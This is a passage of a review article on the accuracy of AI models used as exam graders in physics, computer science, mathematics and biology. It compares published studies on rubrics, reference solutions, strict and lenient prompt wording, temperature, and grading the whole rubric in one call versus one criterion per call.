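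How much a reference helps also depends on what earns marks. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) separated the components of the rubrics for 24 exam questions and found that nearly all of the benefit came from the official answer. A proof has no single result to compare, which may be why a reference solution helped less than a marking scheme on ProofBench. Lin's inexpensive graders also gave very similar marks, with the choice of grader accounting for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. This figure measures consistency between graders rather than agreement with experts.

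### Example essays and unreliable human marks

The essays in the Durham study were about 300 words each, on the history and philosophy of physics. Each script contained five essays, and five people marked every script out of 100. Yeadon and colleagues tried adding the guidance that the human markers had used, then adding five example scripts with their average human marks.

| Condition | Average mark | Standard deviation | Panel's MAE | Panel's rank correlation |
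|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 | – | – |
| Graders, no guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Graders, guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Graders, guidance and examples | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.03 |

With the examples, the panel's error was less than half the 6.8-mark average difference between two human markers, but its ranking of the scripts was no better than chance. The examples spanned the 5th to 95th percentiles, but their marks ranged only from 61 to 71, and the graders mainly learned from them which marks were normal. If the other scripts' marks had a similar spread, giving each of those scripts 67 would have produced an error of about 2 marks, lower than the panel's.

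Yeadon and colleagues attribute the contrast between tasks to "criterion-referenceability", or how far markers can point to visible features that earn marks and apply the same criteria to every answer. A number is right or wrong, and a plot either has labelled axes or doesn't, but the quality of an argument is harder to define. The plots support this explanation, since the graders ranked them well using only a general scale from 0 to 5.

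The essays are weak evidence for it because the human marks were so unreliable. The average rank correlation between two markers was 0.054. If the markers were equally good, a sixth marker's correlation with the average of the other five would be only about 0.11, and even a perfect judge of whatever the five had in common would reach only about 0.47. The AI graders averaged 0.09 without guidance. They marked far too harshly, but these results don't show that they ranked the essays worse than another person would have.

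The essay task therefore combined vague criteria, unreliable human marks and a narrow range of quality, any of which could have lowered the correlation. Separating these effects would require essays that vary widely in quality and on which experts agree. Even when human marks are reliable, models may not agree with them. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two locally run models on general tasks. The ratings of its nine human raters had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so noise in the human ratings is unlikely to be the main reason the models disagreed with them.

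The type of task also affects how well disagreement among the graders predicts the panel's error. On the school and textbook questions, the spread of the five marks had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the panel's error. Sending the 20% of these answers with the widest spread to a person would remove 59% of the total error. The rank correlation was 0.40 on the university exams, 0.13 on the plots and −0.28 on the essays.

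Some of that 0.85 comes from how it is calculated. When the graders disagree on a one-mark question, their average is a fraction, which can't equal a human mark of 0 or 1, so disagreement always counts as error. Rounding the average to a whole mark would correct many of these marks without anyone reading the answers. Disagreement also gives no warning when all five graders make the same mistake, as they did with the swimming pool.

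### Checklists and temperature

Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, varied how detailed the marking criteria were for a single exam problem about a thrown stone. GPT-4o and four physics instructors marked 20 handwritten answers. They marked the first ten with a general rubric that rated six skills from 0 to 3 across the whole solution, and the other ten with a checklist that gave points for particular steps in each part.

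The intraclass correlation among the instructors was 0.88 with the general rubric and 0.94 with the checklist. For answers of middling quality, it was 0.28 with the rubric and 0.89 with the checklist. Tang and colleagues conclude that the checklist made marking more consistent, but the instructors used it on a different set of answers, and only three of the answers marked with the rubric were middling.

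It's also unclear whether the checklist helped GPT-4o. Tang and colleagues measured its agreement by adding it to the four instructors as a fifth rater, so the human marks diluted its errors. In a more direct comparison using their published marks, GPT-4o differed from the instructors' average by 1.4 points out of 18 with the general rubric, and by 1.4 to 2.0 out of 20 with the checklist, depending on the settings. The error is about the same, even though the checklist figures average four runs and the general-rubric figure comes from one. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), which also covers Olympiad scripts, however, credits detailed rubrics for the strong agreement it found with official marks.

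Adding an example answer that had earned full marks to the checklist made GPT-4o's grading much less accurate, raising its error to between 3.0 and 3.6 points. Its scores averaged between 3 and 6 for an answer that the instructors gave 14.5, and between 12.5 and 15.75 for one they gave 6.75. A perfect answer gives no guidance on partial credit, but that hardly explains errors this large. In RealMath-Eval, adding one good and one bad marked example made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Pro's grading, so the loss of accuracy may be specific to GPT-4o or to this prompt.

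Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, had no consistent effect on grading error. As Tang and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.0, GPT-4o's error without the example rose from 1.4 to 1.8 and then 2.0, before falling back to 1.4. In the Durham study, as temperature rose from 0 to 0.8, DeepSeek-V3.2's error stayed between 18.5% and 19.7% with no reference solution, and between 11.0% and 11.2% with the correct one.

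Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make a grader fully repeatable. Over five runs at that setting, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the same mark every time to between 89% and 93% of the answers to questions. Over six runs on 60 essay scripts, no script received the same total every time, and the totals typically varied by about three marks. Its essay rankings were still stable, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 between runs, but they were almost unrelated to the human ranking.

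### Three graders on olympiad physics

The Durham study used short questions, whereas Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PHYSELITE*, used AI graders on full derivations for 11,586 olympiad-level problems, mostly from training materials for Chinese contestants. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro each divided a solution into its main steps and gave each step 1, 0.5 or 0. A solution's process score is the average over its steps and the three graders.

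Experts checked the process scores on 800 solutions by language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean absolute error was 0.09 in both Chinese and English, and it varied by subject and answer type.

| Subject | MAE | Answer type | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 0.06 | Numerical values | 0.07 |
| Electromagnetism | 0.08 | Equations | 0.08 |
| Thermodynamics | 0.09 | Symbolic expressions | 0.09 |
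| Modern physics | 0.12 | Qualitative conclusions | 0.12 |
| Optics | 0.13 | | |

The results by answer type fit the idea that graders do best when there is something definite to check. All three graders solved fewer problems in electromagnetism than in modern physics, yet the grading error was smaller in electromagnetism, so the error in each subject didn't depend simply on how well the graders could solve the problems themselves. This doesn't conflict with the findings of Krumdick and colleagues, because the graders here had reference solutions. The differences between subjects may be partly due to chance. If the 800 solutions had the same mix of subjects as the whole benchmark, only about 57 were on optics and 39 on modern physics.

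When the error for a whole solution is 0.09, the errors on its steps could be larger. Two experts who independently graded 400 of the solutions had an agreement rate of 0.95, while pairs of AI graders had rates from 0.81 to 0.87.

One disagreement involved a problem asking for the total change in entropy when two identical balls at different temperatures come into contact. The solution applied the standard formula to each ball and got the right result. GPT-5.2 gave the step 0.5 because the solution hadn't described the reversible process behind the formula, while the expert gave it 1 because the formula needs only the initial and final temperatures. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how much explanation each grader expected. The grading instructions didn't specify how much to require, and a reference solution wouldn't have settled the disagreement, since both graders accepted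 the physics.

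## Computer science and mathematics exams: strict and lenient instructions

A short instruction to be strict can change a grader's error more than switching models does. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (September 2026) shows this with two practical computer-science exams from one university. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues had 17 open and seven closed models grade the students' code.

In the first exam, on computer vision, 570 students answered three questions worth 35 marks in total. In the second, on machine learning, 1,038 students answered questions worth about 65 marks. Two people marked every submission independently, and the expert score is the average of their marks. Their marks differed by an average of 2.61 on the first exam and 5.13 on the second.

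The AI graders saw the question, a reference solution, a rubric with points for each task, and the student's code, but they couldn't run the code or see its output. Most runs had hidden reasoning switched off.

### Five versions of one prompt

The prompts differ only in their opening lines. Even the neutral prompt contains the word "strict" ("You are a strict but fair teaching assistant"). The strict prompt starts with "You are a HARSH teaching assistant" and adds two instructions. One is to "award the MINIMUM defensible score" for any task that is incomplete, buggy or off the rubric. The other is "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." The rigorous and exacting prompts call for precise use of the rubric but include neither instruction, and the lenient prompt encourages generosity.

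The table gives the MAE on the first exam in marks out of 35, with the bias in brackets.

| Grader | Neutral | Rigorous | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 2.85 (+0.50) | 2.74 (+0.03) | 9.66 (−9.43) | 5.33 (+5.00) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4.32 (−1.52) | 4.88 (−3.49) | 11.55 (−11.50) | 4.55 (+2.29) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 (−2.41) | 6.15 (−5.89) | 26.03 (−26.03) | 4.76 (+3.57) |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3.14 (+0.51) | 3.06 (−0.23) | 3.78 (−2.52) | 4.13 (+3.38) |
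| Gemini Flash-Lite | 3.34 (−1.78) | 3.92 (−3.01) | 5.75 (−5.44) | 4.49 (+4.01) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 (−0.82) | – | 2.75 (−2.09) | 1.79 (+0.82) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 (−1.65) | – | 4.43 (−4.25) | 2.25 (+1.13) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 (−3.24) | – | 5.17 (−5.02) | – |

With the strict prompt, nearly all of GLM's and Gemma's error came from marks that were too low. Mistral gave every student a 0, so its error of 26.03 is the average expert mark. Of the 17 open models, 14 had an error of at least 8 marks, which is about three times the difference between the two human markers. The rigorous and exacting prompts each led to errors that large in only two of 13 open models.

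Size didn't predict which models would resist the strict prompt. Qwen3-Coder-480B's error hardly changed, but that of GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, rose from 5.66 to 21.02. The error of the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B stayed just below 8. All the closed models' errors stayed below 8 too, but a fixed threshold is easier to meet for a model that starts with a very small error. On the first 100 or so students, the strict prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's error from 1.23 to 4.23, about the same multiple as for GLM-4-32B.

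Strict wording may matter less when graders cannot give partial credit. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small open models judge answers as right or wrong, with the correct answer in the prompt. Across six personas, including a strict and a lenient one, the accuracy of the best graders varied by at most 0.55%.

### Which words do the damage

Habibullah and colleagues tested the parts of the strict prompt separately on three models. Each cell gives the MAE out of 35.

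| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Mistral-Small-24B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7.49 | 3.66 | 7.31 |
| "HARSH" sentence only | 9.37 | 5.62 | 8.46 |
| With the minimum-score instruction | 15.55 | 10.33 | 23.45 |
| With the ban on partial credit | 12.92 | 26.04 | 26.04 |
| With both | 20.26 | 26.03 | 26.04 |

The opening sentence alone added less than two marks of error. The ban on partial credit was enough to make Mistral and Llama give everyone a 0, while the minimum-score instruction harmed Qwen's grading more.

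Habibullah and colleagues attribute the increase in error to the two instructions rather than to the adjective. That holds for Mistral, whose error was still 25.05 when "FAIR" replaced "HARSH" and both instructions stayed. For GLM-4-32B, the same replacement reduced the error from 9.66 to 6.41, so the instructions account for only about half of its increase over the neutral prompt, compared with about 60% for Gemma-3-27B. The adjective seems to raise error mainly when combined with the instructions, since changing "strict" to "harsh" in the neutral prompt raised GLM's error by only 0.03 marks and Gemma's by 0.24.

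### Low marks and missing marks

With the strict prompt, GLM and Gemma had errors of similar size but different kinds. Gemma marked nearly everyone down but never gave a 0 on the first question. GLM gave 273 of the 570 students a 0 on that question, and 139 of those 273 still earned marks on the second. Adding marks to every total would partly correct Gemma's grading, but the answers GLM gave a 0 would need to be marked again.

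Some zeros contradicted the grader's explanation. Both human markers gave one student 12 out of 12 on the first question, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave 0, but its explanation listed credit for separate tasks that added up to 10 marks. If the model wrote the score first, as in GTBench, the list couldn't have affected the score.

The ban on partial credit also conflicts with a rubric that gives points for each task, which could explain why some models dropped the rubric's points from the score. This conflict is probably not the main cause, because the error rose for all five models tested without the breakdown of points, and GLM's went from 9.66 to 15.58. The ban also depends on whether the code runs, which the graders could only guess.

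Grading each row of the rubric in a separate call didn't fix the problem for most models either. On 100 students, it reduced GLM's error from 8.90 to 5.01 but left Mistral's at 26.27. Hidden reasoning reduced Gemini Flash-Lite's error with the strict prompt from 5.75 to 3.73, which was still well above its error of 2.05 with reasoning and the neutral prompt.

### The same wording on another exam

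With the strict prompt, ten of the open models graded the machine-learning exam worse and seven graded it better. The table gives the MAE, in marks out of about 65, and the bias.

| Grader | Neutral | Rigorous | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 8.03 (+7.29) | 7.47 (+6.64) | 12.18 (−10.68) | 15.35 (+15.23) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 8.33 (+6.83) | 6.18 (+3.18) | 7.61 (−6.25) | 18.54 (+18.47) |
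| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.96 (+8.16) | 5.89 (+2.96) | 17.32 (−17.20) | 15.56 (+15.44) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.64 (+10.31) | 8.50 (+7.94) | 5.42 (−1.67) | 16.93 (+16.89) |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 7.53 (+5.98) | 5.52 (+2.79) | 9.02 (−7.83) | 17.86 (+17.80) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.40 (+1.18) | – | 3.67 (−1.00) | 4.48 (+3.46) |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.54 (+1.23) | – | 3.70 (−1.38) | 6.29 (+5.83) |

With the neutral prompt, 15 of the 17 open models were too generous on this exam, so lower marks could help. The strict prompt halved Qwen2.5-72B's error by removing most of its bias. Gemma was also one of the seven models that improved, but it went from almost 7 marks too generous to more than 6 marks too harsh. The rigorous prompt was safer for the graders in the table that were tested with it, because it lowered their marks without making any of them too harsh overall.

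Across 16 of the open models (all except Llama-3.1-8B, which gave everyone a 0), the more generous a model was with the neutral prompt, the more the strict prompt reduced its error. The correlation between bias and change in error was −0.73. Some of that correlation is built in, because a very generous grader starts with a large error and has more room to improve.

A teacher can't tell in advance whether an AI grader needs stricter or more lenient instructions. The lenient prompt cut GPT-5.4's error on the first exam from 4.69 to 2.69, but raised it from 4.30 to 8.30 on the second.

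### Where AI graders matched people

The best graders needed no correction. With the neutral prompt, Gemini 3 Flash had almost no bias on the first exam, and its error against the average of two people's marks was 1.64 marks. An average is easier to match than one person's marks, so Habibullah and colleagues also measured the model's distance from each person separately. This averaged 2.07, less than the 2.61 between the two people. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average distance was about 2.2, also less than the gap between the two people. On the second exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error of any grader on the full class, 3.40.

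Small open models reached a similar level after training on about 3,900 human-marked answers from the two exams. On answers from students left out of the training, five models had errors of 1.75 to 2.01 marks on the first exam and 3.29 to 3.53 on the second. After training, none of the three harsher prompts raised any model's error by more than 0.32 marks. Training cut Llama-3.1-8B's error on the first exam with the strict prompt from 25.28 to 1.96. The lenient prompt still raised the trained Qwen3-Coder-30B's error on the second exam from 3.45 to 5.26.

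Training the models on one exam also improved their grading of the other, though by less. The five models' average error on the first exam was 5.54 before training, 3.57 after training on the second exam alone and 1.90 after training on the first. A university that changes its exam would therefore keep part of the benefit of training.

### Partial credit in discrete mathematics

Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, compared a strict grading policy with a liberal one on an undergraduate exam. Six commercial AI graders marked 28 students' answers to seven questions on topics such as proofs, probability and shortest paths. The strict policy, which was the baseline, required "stricter evidence and complete justification". Sapkota and Murshed added the liberal policy after the baseline proved too harsh in a preliminary run. It allowed partial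 credit for valid ideas with imperfect notation or presentation, but did not allow graders to infer reasoning that the student hadn't given.

The table compares the graders' exam totals with the human totals.

| Grader | MAE, baseline | MAE, liberal | Correlation, baseline | Correlation, liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.66 | 8.00 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.46 | 8.16 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
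| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 14.70 | 11.79 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 15.96 | 11.25 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.29 | 11.14 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.39 | 13.75 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The liberal policy reduced every grader's error but did little to improve correlations with the human marks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation fell noticeably, although with 28 students a change of that size could be due to chance. The change also varied by question, with the correlation rising from 0.24 to 0.77 on the first and falling from 0.42 to 0.08 on the last.

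These errors are large compared with the range of totals human graders gave, which the published figures imply was only about 30 marks. If the totals were spread in a typical way over that range, giving every student the class average would have produced an error of about 6 marks, smaller than any in the table.

More generous grading wouldn't have solved this. A grader's bias can't be larger than its MAE, so we can calculate the smallest RMSE that could remain after adding the best constant to every total. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that minimum is 8.5 marks with the baseline policy and 8.6 with the liberal one. The liberal policy probably moved Sonnet's totals closer to the human ones without making it much better at telling the students apart.

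Part of the remaining error may come from the human marks. Sapkota and Murshed don't report how closely two human graders would agree on this exam. File handling could also have contributed, especially for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave unusable results until Sapkota and Murshed split the full set of answers into three parts.

### A proof course where the grader was harsher

An AI grader can be too harsh even without an instruction to be strict. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found this in a Princeton course on economics and computing. One graduate assistant, one undergraduate assistant and an AI grader built on OpenAI's o3-mini all marked 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question, in which later parts depended on earlier ones. In the AI grader, two copies of the model graded each answer independently, and a third chose between their grades.

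Each grader had to pick one level from a solution-quality rubric. In the course's sample rubric, the levels run from a missing or fundamentally flawed answer to a fully correct one, and a solution with all the main ideas but minor gaps gets 6.5 out of 8 points. The table shows how often each pair of graders picked the same level.

| Part | Two assistants | Graduate assistant and grader | Undergraduate assistant and grader |
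|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96.67% | 100% | 96.67% |
| B | 100% | 73.33% | 73.33% |
| C | 73.33% | 63.33% | 63.33% |
| D | 70.00% | 66.67% | 46.67% |
| E | 93.33% | 33.33% | 33.33% |
| All | 86.67% | 67.33% | 62.67% |

Mahinpei and colleagues emphasise that agreement with the grader falls on later parts. But the assistants also agreed with each other less often on parts C and D, where the graduate assistant agreed with the grader almost as often as with the other assistant. Much of the gap between these two agreement rates comes from part E. Without it, the two assistants would agree 85% of the time, and the graduate assistant and the grader 76%. Dependence between the parts may not have caused the fall, because the later parts may simply have been harder to grade.

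When the two assistants disagreed, it was often because one had missed an error. The grader usually found the errors but chose a lower level for flaws that the assistants considered minor. It also deducted credit when students left out steps that the course allowed them to skip. Ma and colleagues had noticed a similar demand for trivial justifications on ProofBench.

The grader sometimes marked a solution down for taking a different approach from the instructor's, even though the prompt stated, partly in capitals, that a student's answer didn't have to match the sample solution. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest writing the course's conventions into the system, including which steps students may skip and how serious each kind of error is. They didn't test whether this would help.

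AI graders are sometimes more lenient than experts when steps depend on one another. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Gemini 2.5 Flash treated a wrong substitution as a minor numerical slip and gave the answer 4 marks out of 5. The human marker gave it 1 because the substitution invalidated the later calculations. A lenient instruction might have helped with the proofs, but it would have moved this mark further from the human marker's.

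### What a change of strictness can correct

Suppose two graders score the same five answers out of 10. Both are 2 points too harsh on average, and a more lenient prompt adds 2 points to every score.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | MAE | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 8 | – | – |
| Grader A | 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Grader A, lenient | 3 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
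| Grader B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Grader B, lenient | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 2.4 | 0 |

Grader A judges the answers correctly but scores them all too harshly, so the lenient prompt corrects every score. Grader B rejects two good arguments and scores the other three answers correctly. The lenient prompt removes Grader B's bias but increases its error, because it adds points to the three scores that were already right and adds too few to the two that were wrong. Both graders have the same MAE and bias before the change, so which grader the prompt will help cannot be predicted from either measure.

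Real graders are a mixture of the two. On the first computer-science exam, the strict prompt made Gemini Flash-Lite's bias 3.66 marks harsher, but the rank correlation between its totals and the experts' only fell from 0.84 to 0.83. Adding marks back could therefore correct most of the error the strict prompt added.

This correction requires only a small set of human-marked answers and no change to the prompt. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested it on essays from ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam, which are scored out of 1,000. Shifting each grader's scores to match the human average on ten essays reduced the average RMSE from 191 to 167. Using 100 essays reduced it only to 160, because the remaining error came from disagreements about particular essays.

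Some graders also bunch their marks too closely together, which adding a constant can't correct. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) tested a further correction that stretches the marks until they are as spread out as the human ones. Compared with a simple shift, this raised Claude's QWK from 0.39 to 0.49 but also raised its MAE from 7.39 to 7.58. Stretching the marks also enlarges the grader's mistakes, so an answer it wrongly placed near the bottom of the class ends up even further from the mark it deserved.

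## The RAND comparison: one rubric prompt or many separate judgments

An AI grader with a ten-item rubric can read the answer once and give a total, or it can judge each item in a separate call while a program adds up the points. Separate calls cost more, so they are worth using only if they improve the grades. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared these two approaches and three more elaborate ones.

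| Method | How it produces a score |
|---|---|
| One prompt | One call with the experts' rubric returns the total. |
| Item by item | A separate call for each item returns 0 or 1, and a program adds up the results. |
| Rewritten rubric | A model first rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, decision rules and examples. |
| Decomposed criteria | A model breaks a general rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a program weights their scores. |
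| Optimised prompt | A program tries many versions of the prompt and keeps the one with the smallest error on synthetic answers. |

The graders were Claude 3.5 Haiku and four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini version of each), all from 2024 or early 2025. None uses hidden reasoning.

Two of the four test sets come from specialist biology. One has 48 written answers, each graded against its own list of 1 to 22 one-point items, and the expert score is the mean of three biologists' marks. The other has 70 logs of AI agents working through multi-step tasks, each scored from 0 to 6 by one biologist. The remaining two sets, school essays and AI replies to harmful requests, aren't technical, and Dev and colleagues tested decomposed criteria only on those two.

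### Forty-eight answers and seventy logs

The first table gives the MAE on the 48 answers as a share of the available marks.

| Grader | One prompt | Item by item | Rewritten rubric | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.149 | 0.283 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.192 | 0.213 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.184 | 0.204 |
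| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.258 | 0.251 |

The three weaker graders did better when grading item by item and the two stronger ones did worse, but only Haiku's change is clearly larger than the margin of error. Its 95% intervals barely overlap: 0.207 to 0.323 with one prompt and 0.109 to 0.208 item by item. If the intervals are treated as independent, Haiku's improvement is about 2.8 standard errors, and the other four differences are each less than one.

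Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to handle several criteria in one prompt. Given a ten-item list in one prompt, the grader has to check every item, keep count and report the total, all without hidden reasoning. A weak model may instead give a number that fits its overall impression. Grading item by item only requires it to answer ten separate yes-or-no questions. This would explain why errors varied less between graders with the item-by-item method, ranging from 0.136 to 0.155, than with one prompt, where they ranged from 0.120 to 0.263.

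The item-by-item error also fell as the lists got longer, although only a few questions had very long lists. Some of that fall is expected, because wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. If a grader gets 15% of its verdicts wrong, equally often in each direction, its average error is 15% of the marks on a one-item list but about 8% on a 16-item list.

On the agent logs, splitting made all five graders worse.

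| Grader | One prompt | Item by item | Rewritten rubric | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 0.076 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.041 | 0.086 | 0.045 | 0.188 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.105 | 0.131 | 0.214 | 0.198 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.052 | 0.188 |

For every grader, the 95% intervals for single-prompt and item-by-item grading overlap. That doesn't rule out a real difference, and for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini the gap is about two standard errors. The five results aren't independent evidence, because all the graders read the same 70 logs. Haiku's error rose here too with item-by-item grading, so splitting the rubric doesn't always help a weak grader.

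Dev and colleagues recommend the single prompt as the default, and their main finding is that it cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That drop comes from using a better model, because the baseline graders also used a single prompt but ran on weaker models (GPT-4.1 nano for the agent logs and an open model called Prometheus for the replies to harmful requests). The evidence for the single prompt over the other methods is in the tables above, where several of the differences are within the margin of error.

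Using one prompt, GPT-4.1 graded the 48 answers in 16 seconds for about 16 US cents, while each of three research assistants without specialist training took about four hours, at a cost of $240. GPT-4.1's average error was lower than the assistants' 0.187, but the difference was not significant once Dev and colleagues allowed for differences between individual graders.

### Rewritten rubrics and synthetic answers

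Rewriting the rubric didn't clearly help any grader on either biology set. On the agent logs, it increased error for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by well over the margin of error, and GPT-4.1's error more than tripled.

The published rewrite of the essay rubric contains obvious mistakes. The grader rates an essay from 1 to 6 on five dimensions, and fixed rules turn those ratings into a score. An essay rated 3 on every dimension fits none of the rules, because a score of 3 requires at least one dimension rated 2. A score of 2 requires a dimension rated 1, but another rule gives every such essay a score of 1. Even so, GPT-4.1's error on the essays was 0.131 with the rewrite and 0.134 with the original, so the model probably didn't apply the rules literally.

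The optimised prompts failed more badly. DSPy, the program that optimised them, needs many graded answers to try prompts on, so Dev and colleagues made synthetic ones and saved the real ones for testing. GPT-4.1 wrote each answer to deserve a certain score, and o4-mini graded it. Dev and colleagues kept the answer only if o4-mini's score matched the intended one and the text wasn't too similar to an existing answer. An expert then reviewed the set and corrected any wrong scores.

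This filter favours answers that are easy to grade. If GPT-4.1 writes an answer meant to score 3 and o4-mini gives it a 4, the program discards it, even though borderline answers like that one are the most useful for tuning a grader. Dev and colleagues also think the synthetic answers differed from real ones in other ways, and that this is why prompts tuned on them didn't carry over to real answers.

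The results for decomposed criteria support this explanation, because Dev and colleagues set the weights using synthetic essays. They measured the error on synthetic essays held out from the tuning, so it should have been a fair estimate for similar essays.

| Grader | Decomposed, synthetic essays | Decomposed, real essays | One prompt, real essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.090 | 0.142 | 0.128 |
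| GPT-4o mini | 0.109 | 0.167 | 0.129 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.110 | 0.180 | 0.136 |

All three errors were more than 50% larger on real essays. Someone who had only the synthetic results would have expected decomposition to beat the single prompt.

The failure on the agent logs may be due to a broken optimised prompt or output format rather than poor synthetic data. Four of the graders had exactly the same error there, 0.188, and their significance test results were identical to four decimal places. The simplest explanation is that all four gave every log the same score.

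### One call or one call per criterion

RAND's single-prompt method makes one call and returns a total, while its other main method, grading item by item, makes many calls and returns a verdict on each item. The differences in error could have come from either the number of calls or the type of output. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared separate calls with a single call that returns separate verdicts.

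The RAND comparison used three inexpensive models from 2026 on nine sets of answers. Only one set is technical. It contains 121 students' chemistry answers, with about seven yes-or-no criteria each and a teaching assistant's verdicts for comparison. The table shows the share of the grader's verdicts that matched the teaching assistant's, and how many percentage points that share changed when the grader judged the whole rubric in one call or used more reasoning.

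| Grader | One criterion per call | Whole rubric in one call | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8% | −0.9 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1% | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.0% | +2.2 | −0.6 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero, and the data rule out changes of more than about five points. Results on the other eight sets were mixed. The clearest effect was on essays by English learners, where judging the whole rubric at once raised Luna's and Gemini's accuracy by about six points.

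Separate calls changed some of the graders' verdicts. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran the same whole-rubric requests twice, 14% of Luna's verdicts changed. About 23% changed between the whole-rubric and separate-call runs on the same answers. The extra changes went in both directions, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

Separate calls needed 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini. Most of the cost comes from the text a model generates, and the model has to reason about and explain every verdict either way.

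Separate calls may work better for longer material. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 yes-or-no criteria with human verdicts. Of these, 1,615 apply to research reports written by AI systems and 843 to logs of coding agents, which are about seven times as long. In one example, a coding assistant rightly refused to reveal a secret key but disclosed a hidden instruction while doing so. The criterion was whether the assistant had kept its instructions private, but the grader passed it because the assistant was right to withhold the key.

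The best graders came close to human accuracy when they checked one criterion per call. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% in balanced accuracy on the research reports, where two groups of human annotators averaged 94.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on the coding logs, where the humans averaged 90.5%. The human figures are probably slightly too high, because Peng and colleagues rechecked only the cases on which the two groups disagreed, so any mistake both groups made counted as correct.

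Peng and colleagues then gave six of the graders several criteria in one call. Accuracy changed little on the research reports, but on the coding logs all six graders did worse once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. The size of these losses is uncertain because the test used only a fifth of the data. That included about 29 coding criteria that the agents had failed, and one changed verdict on those could move a grader's overall score by nearly two points. Still, it is unlikely that all six graders did worse by chance.

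RAND found the opposite on its agent logs, where separate calls increased the error. But RuVerBench counts wrong verdicts, while RAND measured the error in the total score. If a grader wrongly passes one item out of six on every log, it gets 83% of its verdicts right but makes every total one point too high. RAND's single-prompt graders also weren't required to give separate verdicts, so their results don't show how well they would have judged each item. A student who needs to know which steps were wrong may get better feedback from separate calls, even if the total is less accurate.

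Separate calls could also be riskier for proofs than for the 48 biology answers, where an item is usually either present or missing. Ospanov and colleagues suspected that weak graders on Trojan-Bench kept giving credit after a false step, even within a single call. Judging each step separately might make this more likely.

### Strict wording and repeated votes on RuVerBench

The effect of strict wording varied as much between graders on RuVerBench as on the computer-science exams. On the coding logs, telling graders to require explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. Kimi doesn't fit that conclusion, since it was the strongest of the six graders on these logs and its score still changed more than GPT-OSS-120B's. These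 results come from the same small sample.

Voting over repeated runs helped more on the coding logs than on the reports, and most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. Some graders vary too little for a vote to change much. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict in all eight runs on about 97% of criteria. It matched experts best of the four graders, across more than 3,400 pairs of answers and criteria.

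### More reasoning and more expensive models

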